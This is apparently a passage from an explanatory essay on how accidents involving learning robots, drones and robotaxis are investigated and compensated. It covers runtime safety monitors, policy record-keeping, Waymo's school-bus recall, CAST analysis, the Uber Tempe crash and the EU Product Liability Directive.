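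The safe controller has to take over early enough for the cart to stop in time. A cart moving at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 2 metres a second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres. To stay 1.2 metres from a rack, the cart must start braking at least 3.2 metres away. If another cart is approaching at the same speed, both need room to brake, so they must start braking when they are at least 2 + 2 + 1.2 = 5.2 metres apart. This assumes the other cart brakes too, so a guarantee for one robot may depend on guarantees about all the others.

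A safe controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can reliably bring a machine back under control. If the region is small, the safe controller must take over early, which wastes much of the learned controller's ability. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce this loss for mobile robots. The system chooses among several safe controllers and works out the region for the current conditions. It kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another remedy, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the learned one to avoid unnecessary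 takeovers.

Simplex also helps after an accident if the system records which controller was in charge at each moment. If the worker was hurt after the takeover, investigators can examine a short program whose behaviour engineers have already analysed. If no takeover happened, investigators can check whether the monitor had bad data, the wrong threshold or an internal fault.

The warehouse's zone monitor had a more basic weakness, since both carts were free to move when it sent no signal. Engineers could instead have the monitor send a regular permission signal and make the carts stop when it doesn't arrive. A broken monitor would then halt work instead of leaving people unprotected. Stopping is not always safe, though, because a stationary cart may block an exit and a drone can't stop in the air when its motors fail.

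### What a machine may teach itself

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also limits learning. It requires the manufacturer to fix the limits of a machine's safety functions during the risk assessment. It forbids the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and expressly includes the learning phase. A machine whose behaviour evolves must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

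Under the regulation, a cart may still learn a faster route if the change could not create a hazard. This can be hard to judge. Cart B's route, for example, might have been harmless until the planner sent cart A into the same aisle. Manufacturers must also assess the risks of interaction between machines arranged and controlled as a single whole. Carts, a planner and a monitor from three firms may well count as such a whole, but each firm could argue that another was responsible for combining them.

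The regulation also requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Separate rules in the regulation cover keeping such records for the authorities. The regulation excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, so it is relevant to warehouse carts but generally not to robotaxis or delivery drones.

### Recovering the policy that acted

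Even a frozen policy is of little use to investigators if nobody can find the right version. To recover it, they need:

- the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training
- the configuration, such as speed limits and alarm thresholds
- the maps, traffic figures and other stored experience
- the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which a program generates its random choices
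- the learning data, in the order in which the robot used them
- the time at which each robot received each update

A software version number may not cover all of this. In 2026, Waymo recalled vehicles that might drive into standing water on faster roads. According to its filing with NHTSA, it updated the vehicles' maps and tightened the weather limits on their operation before it had a permanent remedy. The seeds also matter for the causal calculations, because investigators can use them to recover the random choices a policy made, though not the chance events in the warehouse.

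For a robot that learns in use, the operator can either save copies of the policy (snapshots) or save the learning data and repeat the learning later. For example, if a cart's policy has 10 million weights of 4 bytes each, one snapshot takes 40 megabytes. If the cart works 20 hours a day and learns from one 50-kilobyte image a second, the learning data takes 3.6 gigabytes a day.

| Kept for one cart over a year | Approximate size | What investigators must do |
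|---|---|---|
| A copy every working hour | 292 GB | Load a copy up to an hour old |
| A copy every day | 15 GB | Load a copy up to a day old |
| The first policy and all learning data | 1,314 GB | Repeat up to a year of learning |
| Daily copies and the last 30 days of learning data | 123 GB | For a recent incident, load a copy and repeat less than a day of learning |

On these assumptions, frequent copies take less storage than all the learning data, and investigators can use them immediately. Repeating the learning takes computing time and may not produce exactly the same weights, because software timing can vary between runs. But copies show only that cart B's policy changed on Tuesday, while the learning data may show which experiences taught it to push. The last option in the table is probably the most sensible for many fleets. The operator can test it in advance by repeating the learning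 between two saved copies and checking that the result matches the second copy.

Keeping records is easier for fleets that learn only through central software releases. A driving network with 10 billion weights of 2 bytes each would take 20 gigabytes, but all 3,067 vehicles in Waymo's recall could share one saved copy of each release. The operator would still need to know which release each vehicle had at any moment.

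### Auditing Waymo's school-bus fix

In its report to NHTSA on the school-bus recall, for example, Waymo explained that the feature meant to keep its vehicles from holding up buses was older than the prediction software that made it misfire. An auditor who tested only the new prediction software by itself, or skipped the older feature because nobody had changed it, could have missed the fault.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the changes had made its vehicles better than human drivers in such situations. But Austin's school district told NHTSA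 of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software.

Because the correction reached the vehicles over 12 days, an incident in that period might have involved either version. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to identify the version running in each incident "at a level of specificity to capture software and hardware updates". Waymo also had to list every relevant change since March 2020, giving the reason, the versions before and after, and whether the old version had been withdrawn.

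For incidents that did not fall under its crash-reporting order, the regulator asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. It also asked for a view of the vehicle's planned paths and its predictions about other road users, and a brief explanation of each decision. If the video did not fully explain the behaviour, Waymo was to add any other information that had influenced the decision.

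The incidents continued. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on 12 January. The query NHTSA opened on 6 November covers 2,895 vehicles. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news post based on the regulator's opening document. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

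Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix, but that doesn't prove the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks, and about 36 more passed between the fix and the query. If ten incidents happened in the first period and the weekly rate then fell by 70%, the second period would still have produced twelve. A fairer test would compare incidents per encounter with a stopped bus under each version. NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each vehicle had, so it may be able to make this comparison if Waymo can divide the encounters by date.

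Reuters reported that the query will also examine what caused the later incidents. The causes may differ. On 12 January, for example, the remote assistant gave the vehicle a wrong answer, so the correction itself might have worked as intended. Waymo's November release also made other changes to behaviour around school buses, so an improvement in the overall rate would not show which change had helped.

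Investigators could learn more by running both the faulty and the corrected release on the data recorded in each later incident. If both versions drive on, the correction was not enough for that situation. If only the corrected version drives on, one of the November changes may have introduced a new problem. If the corrected version stays put although the real vehicle drove on, the rerun probably lacks something, such as the assistant's answer or a more recent software change.

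### What the limits cost, and what rules miss

Freezing a system can make it less useful and sometimes less safe. A delivery drone that isn't allowed to update its map during use can't learn about a crane that another drone has just hit. A frozen robot also repeats its mistakes until somebody issues a new release, and long approval procedures would leave known faults in place for longer. After Waymo's committee decided to correct the school-bus fault, another 18 days passed before the last vehicle had the new software.

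Supporters of limits can reply that the danger comes mainly from untested and unrecorded changes. A fleet can immediately share a crane's position and log the time, while the rules for flying near obstacles stay fixed. An operator can also restrict what the robots do while engineers work on the software. In 2026, after problems around freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes, according to another recall report filed with NHTSA. Such restrictions reduce trips and revenue, but they don't require anyone to rush out a correction.

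More fundamentally, a monitor can check only the rules somebody has written, and probably nobody in the warehouse wrote that two carts must not push the same rack. A general rule, such as a limit on pushing force, would help because it would apply whatever had brought the carts to the rack. But general rules can't cover everything, and a strict rule that carts must keep away from racks would also stop them from collecting goods.

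Even a well-written rule works only if the software has accurate information. "Stay stopped while the bus's stop arm is out" is clear, but the software has to recognise the bus and its signals to apply it. A monitor that relied on the remote assistant's answer on 12 January would have allowed the robotaxi to go.

Investigators can still check a rule that was missing at the time of an accident. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library can check saved data as well as live data, so investigators could write the rule about two carts and one rack and run it over months of old logs. If the carts had often pushed racks together without toppling one, the accident would look much less like a freak event. This check requires logs with enough data to distinguish a push from a near approach, such as the force on each cart's motors.

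## Investigating the organisation around the machine

People decide which rules a monitor will check, how much a cart may learn and how many staff will watch it. Many safety scientists therefore want investigators to spend more time on those decisions than on the machine's last command before the harm.

That command may have been correct by the machine's own specification. In the *STPA Handbook*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson points out that components can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed. A list of events can also lead investigators to stop too early. In slides from 2011, Leveson lists the events before a ferry capsized: a crew member overslept, a deckhand did not close the doors, the bosun did not check them, and the captain was in a hurry to leave. An investigator who stopped there could easily blame the deckhand without learning why the captain was in a hurry, or how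 anyone on the bridge was supposed to know that the doors were open.

*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare slides, uses the term "root cause seduction" for the mistake of settling on an operator's error or a technical fault and correcting it without changing the process that produced it. The same accident then happens again. Hindsight bias makes this worse, because a danger that is obvious after an accident may not have been obvious to the people working before it.

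The search for a culprit also gives people a reason to keep quiet. An engineer who suspects that her threshold setting kept the zone monitor from halting the carts could help investigators more than anyone, but she has the most to lose by telling them. The evidence for this comes mainly from aviation, where confidential reporting has a long history, so it may not apply to robot firms.

### Accidents as failures of control

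Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A safety constraint is a condition that must always hold, such as "no cart pushes a rack while a person is within reach of it". Controllers, which may be programs, people or organisations, enforce the constraint through commands, training, budgets or laws. They need feedback, such as sensor readings or incident reports.

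Each controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls. A manager's process model is a set of beliefs, and a program's is the data it has stored. If the picture is wrong, a controller can do its job carefully and still cause harm. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller doesn't take an action that safety requires.
- It takes an action that creates a hazard.
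- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues for too long.

STAMP extends an investigation beyond the people who were using the machine. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that leading theories of military accidents focus too narrowly, and traces accidents involving software to how armed forces bought and developed the software. For the warehouse, investigators would therefore read the contracts with the three suppliers as well as the carts' logs.

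### Investigating the fallen rack with CAST

CAST, or causal analysis based on system theory, is the investigation method that Leveson built on STAMP. Investigators begin by stating the harm, the hazard that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented it. They then list the events and write questions beside them instead of conclusions. For example, next to "the monitor sent no halt", they might write "which carts did its data place in the aisle?"

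They then draw the control structure, a diagram with the most senior controllers at the top and the physical equipment at the bottom. Downward arrows show control and upward arrows show feedback. For each controller, they record its duty, what it did, and what it took to be true at the time. Suppose they find the following in the warehouse.

| Controller | What it controls | Its duty | What it took to be true |
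|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse manager | Contracts, site rules and staff | Make sure the three firms' products are safe together | Each firm had tested its own product, so the combination was safe |
| Planner | The carts' assigned routes | Keep the carts out of each other's way | Cart B was still using last week's route |
| Zone monitor | Halt commands to both carts | Halt the carts if two enter the same aisle | The planner's list of routes was accurate, and it put only cart A in the aisle |
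| Carts A and B | Their own motors | Stop at fixed obstacles | The rack was a pallet, which carts may nudge |

The planner and the monitor both worked as designed, so an engineer who tested the monitor by itself would have found no fault. The monitor sent no halt because its data showed only one cart in the aisle. Those data were wrong because nothing required cart B to report the route it had learned.

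Investigators next ask why each controller's conduct seemed reasonable at the time. The manager may have bought the monitor when all the carts followed fixed routes and the planner's list was therefore always right. A later update let the carts learn, and nobody reviewed the monitor because nobody had changed it. Investigators therefore examine the whole structure, including how it changed, who was supposed to tell whom, and whether anyone had a reason to ignore a problem.

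Finally, they recommend changes and name someone to check that each change works. Here, carts could report new routes before using them, the monitor could use the carts' measured positions, and the manager could make one firm responsible for testing all three products together. The causal calculation, by contrast, gave the monitor the highest degree of responsibility. That is a fair measure of what would have prevented the accident that day, but replacing the monitor with another of the same design would leave the same problem.

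CAST has weaknesses too. It produces no numbers, and two teams may draw different diagrams or stop at different levels of management. It also takes a lot of work. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a short guide based on Leveson's CAST handbook, responds that investigators can learn more by analysing fewer accidents more deeply. But a large fleet may produce hundreds of near misses, and someone still has to choose which to analyse.

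Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) has tried CAST on cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms. SEI's *CAST for AI Systems* (2025) concludes that the method may be an effective way to learn from these cases. But such a collection relies heavily on news reports, which rarely reveal what an engineer or a manager believed before the accident.

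### The last six seconds in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe is the best-documented case of an investigation that examined a machine's decisions and then the company behind them. The NTSB used the test vehicle's data to reconstruct what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Elaine Herzberg | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
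| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Uber |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately staying still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the Uber's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the Uber's path |

The changing labels did so much harm because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever its classification changed. It therefore never detected that one object had been moving steadily across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were, and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane.

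The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the human operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

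Both the one-second delay and the limits on braking mattered. Braking could build up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed, so it needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, which was longer than the time left before impact. A rough calculation suggests that if the software had started braking immediately within those limits, the speed at impact would have been 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up faster, at up to 20 metres per second cubed.

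The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, got similar results with a real car and a moving dummy.

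### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator in the driving seat to deal with emergencies. Video from a camera facing her showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

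The operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, which showed the route and let operators note unusual events. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. Without these records, investigators might have spent months examining the tablet's design.

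But the vehicle's data could not show why she was alone in the car, so the NTSB needed interviews and company documents. Uber had used two people in each vehicle until the autumn of 2017, one to watch the road and one to make notes. It then combined the two jobs, partly to run more vehicles. This removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator more to do.

Interviews and documents also showed that Uber knew about the danger of people crossing outside crosswalks, which its software did not allow for. Uber trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians, and operators said they often encountered them. In Leveson's terms, the software's designers either did not receive the feedback that reached the training staff or did not change the software in response.

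Supervisors could have watched the videos of their operators, but said they rarely did. They checked mainly after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 operators had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. It also encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their colleagues. Since a report could lead to dismissal, it is not surprising that nobody had reported this operator.

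The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying close attention to a system that rarely fails. The board attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The board also cited as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

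Leveson would probably object to a statement that puts the operator first and the company second. The board's remedies were closer to her approach, since all six recommendations went to organisations. Two went to the federal road-safety regulator, two to the state of Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. Separately, the city of Tempe replaced a decorative brick area on the central reservation, which looked like a footpath leading to the road, with rocks that are hard to walk on.

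Carl Macrae, who led the staged exoskeleton investigation, later reanalysed the published reports on Tempe in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). Macrae groups the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or could know) and cultural. Only the technological group is mainly about the machine. The framework gives investigators a useful list of places to look, but it comes from a single accident, in which one company both developed and operated the vehicle. In the warehouse, the gaps between firms may matter more than the culture of any one of them.

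### Drones and robotaxis, 2025–2026

The NTSB reached its findings on the Lake Eola drone show crash in September 2026. They included poor oversight and configuration errors, such as an incorrect centre point for the show, according to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local news report. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) adds that the board considered the errors preventable and found that they occurred before and during the show.

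The NTSB's preliminary report had already described how the crew came to launch. About five drones would not accept their launch data, and the crew got all 500 onto the network only about five minutes before the show. They restarted the fleet, removed two drones that still had problems, and saw green indicators for the rest. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The green indicators evidently did not cover that file, so the pilot wrongly thought the fleet was ready. The boundary meant to keep drones away from the audience had also been set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

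Investigators received memory cards from about 42 of the affected drones. The cards could help show where each drone flew, but not why the crew had missed a step. The operator, Sky Elements, proposed three measures for its crews, none of which changes how a drone flies: more time on site to reduce time pressure, a call to a senior pilot before each launch to confirm that the crew had completed every step, and more training.

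The NTSB has not yet published comparable findings on robotaxis. Its preliminary account of the Austin school bus incident of 12 January 2026 left the cause open, but two days after its release School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The remote assistant gave the wrong answer, but Waymo designed the question, trained the assistant or hired someone to do so, and decided that one answer was enough to send the vehicle past a school bus. A CAST investigation would examine all three decisions. The NTSB has since added an incident of 25 March to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, so it may be able to see whether different assistants made the same mistake.

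NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January that raises similar questions. A Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside a primary school and was empty when a nine-year-old ran into the road between two cars in a queue. The Waymo braked but hit her at an unspecified speed, and she reported minor injuries. It had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. At that speed, it had left the slower zone less than two seconds earlier.

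An investigator looking only at the vehicle would ask whether it could have detected the child or braked sooner. Looking at the organisations too would mean asking why the slower zone ended there, how the school managed its morning traffic, and whether Waymo had considered avoiding drop-offs at schools when children were arriving. The preliminary report doesn't answer these questions or give a probable cause.

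### What victims, insurers and courts need

People hurt by a robot want to know who must answer for the harm, and may not care about the history of a company's safety culture. Insurers have to decide who pays, and courts have to decide whether a particular defendant's conduct made a difference. An explanation that spreads the causes over managers, suppliers and regulators can make it easier for each to avoid responsibility.

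The last action before an incident is sometimes the most important fact. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a grandmother inside. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that federal safety investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Investigators examining the organisation would also ask why the driver did this and whether the car's design made such a mistake more likely. But the victim's family and the insurers needed to know whether a person or the software had accelerated, and they had an answer within weeks.

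Supporters of blame-free investigation reply that one inquiry should not try both to explain an accident and to assign blame for it. The NTSB does not assign fault, and its regulations describe its investigations as having "no adverse parties". A federal statute bars the use of its accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages. Companies and witnesses can therefore help the board with less fear that its conclusions will be used against them in those lawsuits. Police, insurers and courts carry out their own inquiries and apply their own standards of proof.

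In practice, the two kinds of inquiry overlap. In Tempe, the board used streaming records that the police had obtained. A witness who knows that both inquiries are under way may say little to either. The public can also read a safety finding as a verdict, as the school bus headline shows. A CAST diagram lists each controller's duty beside its actions, which is very close to what a lawyer needs to prove negligence. If lawyers can obtain the diagram, engineers will be more careful about what they tell the people drawing it.

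Separate inquiries can also reach very different results. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was the only one penalised in the criminal case, although the board had directed none of its recommendations at her. The results differ because a court judges past conduct, while a safety board tries to prevent the next crash. Someone who read only the court's decision would learn little about why the operator was alone in the car.

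Safety inquiries are also slow. The board took 20 months to adopt its report on Tempe. At Lake Eola, a drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery, and the findings came almost 21 months later.

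## Compensating victims without a full explanation

A safety board can take years to explain an accident, and some philosophers doubt that even a complete explanation would always identify someone who deserves the blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it, which requires knowing how it will behave. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in use, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict a harmful action. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. In the warehouse, the engineers who built cart B never saw the route it learned that week, and the manager didn't choose it.

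Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft was unpredictable, the commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish an aircraft. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths, though few people would ban warehouse carts for the same reason.

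Many critics reply that people are responsible for the risks they choose to take. A firm that sells a learning cart knows that the cart may learn something dangerous, even if nobody can say what. Matthias's argument may clear the engineers of blame for this particular push, but not for releasing a cart whose learning nobody checked. Sven Nyholm added in 2018 that people usually set robots' goals, watch the robots and can change them, so responsibility should be assigned according to those roles. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into several responsibility gaps with different causes. For example, a firm may owe the public an account of what happened even if it is not culpable.

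These replies fit the best-documented cases. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB easily found decisions at Uber to criticise. The replies are weaker if everyone took reasonable care and the rack fell anyway. Perhaps nobody then deserves blame, but the worker still has medical bills and lost wages.

The law can handle compensation separately from blame. Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full sum from any one of the firms responsible. Under an insurer-first rule, an insurer pays the victim and argues with the other firms afterwards. None of these rules requires anyone to establish why a policy chose an action, although the firms may still want to know when they divide the cost.

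### Defects in products that learn

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and combines strict and joint liability. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used for work. The injured worker could therefore claim under it, but the warehouse could not claim for its broken rack.

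Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a cart or in the cloud. The maker of a complete product is liable for defective components that it built in or agreed to. These can include digital services, such as a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. But a maker doesn't agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible. If the warehouse connected the planner to the carts without the cart maker's agreement, the cart maker would not be liable for the planner's defects.

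A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those on the directive's list matter for fleets:

- the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale
- the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, including connected ones
- the moment when it left the maker's control, if that was later than the sale
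- any recall
- if its whole purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so

In the recitals, which guide courts in reading the articles, the European Union states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. It thus treats unpredictability as a risk the manufacturer chose to take by selling the product. Matthias sees unpredictability as a reason not to hold the manufacturer responsible, but the two positions are compatible because a firm can owe compensation without deserving blame.

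The recitals also let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The idea comes from a 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*. The court held that devices from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. This should work well for a fleet whose vehicles all run the same software release, but it is less clear that two carts still belong to one series after months of learning separately.

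### What a claimant has to prove

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Manufacturers hold most of the evidence, so the directive lets claimants ask the court to order disclosure once they have presented enough to make the claim plausible. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require that these be easy to understand. An order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. Defendants can also request evidence from the claimant.

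If the evidence is missing or too difficult to interpret, the court may have to presume part of the claim.

| What the court accepts as shown | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect |
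| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Under them, a product also breaks a mandatory safety rule if it lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. They explicitly mention machine learning in their discussion of excessive difficulty. Claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works, or even how its features make the causal link hard to prove. But complexity alone isn't enough, because claimants must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

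The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, that legal requirements caused the defect, or that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed it. The last of these, the development risk defence, depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a firm cannot rely on its own ignorance.

A maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software within its control, including updates and, according to the recitals, machine-learning algorithms. Cart B's maker therefore may not be able to rely on the cart having learned its route after the sale. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It is also liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, but not if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

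### The fallen rack in court

Suppose the directive applies to all three suppliers' products and, as the CAST investigators found, the carts misclassified the rack as a pallet and the monitor had no information about cart B's route. The worker knows none of this. She can show her injuries, a colleague's account of two carts pushing the rack, and that the carts weren't halted, which should be enough to make her claim plausible.

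| Firm | Evidence the court could order | Her main argument | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart maker | Both carts' logs, cart B's saved policies and learning data, the risk assessment | The carts pushed a fixed rack | Cart B learned this behaviour after the sale |
| Planner's supplier | The routes assigned that day and the traffic figures behind them | The planner ignored routes that the carts had learned | Cart B never reported its route |
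| Monitor's supplier | The positions it received, its halt rule and its history of halts | The monitor existed to prevent such accidents and did not | All carts followed fixed routes when the monitor went on sale |

She would probably have the strongest case against the cart maker. The maker's defence fails if it could still update the carts. She could use the presumption for obvious malfunctions, or argue that a learned policy is too complex for her to explain. The maker could offer evidence that pushing the rack was not a malfunction, because the carts were meant to nudge objects, but people are entitled to expect a cart to distinguish a pallet from a loaded rack.

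Neither push was a but-for cause on its own, but one firm built both carts. If the same defect made both carts push, the rack would not have fallen without that defect, so the defect was a but-for cause. If different firms had built the carts, each could again argue that the other's cart would have caused the accident anyway, and the court would have to rely on national causation rules or on the presumptions.

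Under this law, the monitor's failure to prevent the accident counts towards a finding of defect, because preventing such accidents was its purpose. This differs from an engineering test, since the monitor worked as designed. Its supplier could reply that the design was sound until somebody let the carts learn. That defence would be weaker if the supplier knew about the change and could still update the monitor.

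The warehouse operator, which is not one of the three defendants, may have some of the best evidence. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so the worker would have to rely on national procedure to get the operator's logs. The operator might count as a manufacturer if it combined the products into a system for its own use, but it could dispute this. National law on workplace accidents may also stop employees from suing their employer.

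An injured worker may not need a lawsuit to get her first payment. Many countries have workplace accident insurance that pays without a finding of defect, and the directive leaves such schemes in place. An insurer that has paid her can take over her claim against the makers.

### How the firms divide the bill

If a court finds all three firms liable for damages of €300,000, the worker can collect the whole sum from any one of them without waiting while the firms argue. If the monitor's supplier is bankrupt, the other two bear the loss. A mistake by the warehouse manager would not reduce what the firms owe her, but her own mistake might.

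A firm that has paid can then seek contributions from the others under national law. The directive gives no formula for these contributions. Courts do not have to use the Shapley shares from the causal calculation, but the shares show what the firms would have to argue about.

| Firm | Shares without the planner | Shares with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Cart maker (both carts) | €100,000 | €100,000 |
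| Monitor's supplier | €200,000 | €175,000 |
| Planner's supplier | – | €25,000 |

On these figures, the monitor's supplier would save €25,000 by proving that the planner contributed, while the cart maker would gain nothing. The firms therefore still need a detailed account of the accident. Under the directive, they settle this dispute at a later stage, and the worker does not have to pay for it.

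A firm can waive its right to a contribution by contract. If the planner's supplier was a small business when it put its software on the market, and the cart maker built that software into its carts, the two could have agreed that the cart maker would not seek a contribution from the supplier. The European Union allows such agreements to protect small software firms, but they may also leave the firm that wrote the faulty software with no financial reason to help explain it.

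### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, but the 1985 law still covers only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product first sold that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

Carts sold earlier generally stay under the old law, which matters because fleets last for years. A substantial modification can bring them under the new law, and according to the recitals, this may result from a software update or continuous learning. Learning a slightly faster route would be unlikely to qualify. But if a cart learned to do something its maker had never assessed, and this created a new hazard, the law could treat the cart as a new product from the moment of the change. Lawyers would then need the dated copies of its policy as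 much as engineers do.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were going to be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that three states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's consultation closed on 12 November, but no government bill had followed by early December. A victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has adopted it, so someone hurt in a country that is late may have to use the old rules.

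The national laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which may make the presumptions easier to obtain. Finland also excludes the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products. The same evidence might therefore make a cart maker liable in Finland but not in Germany.

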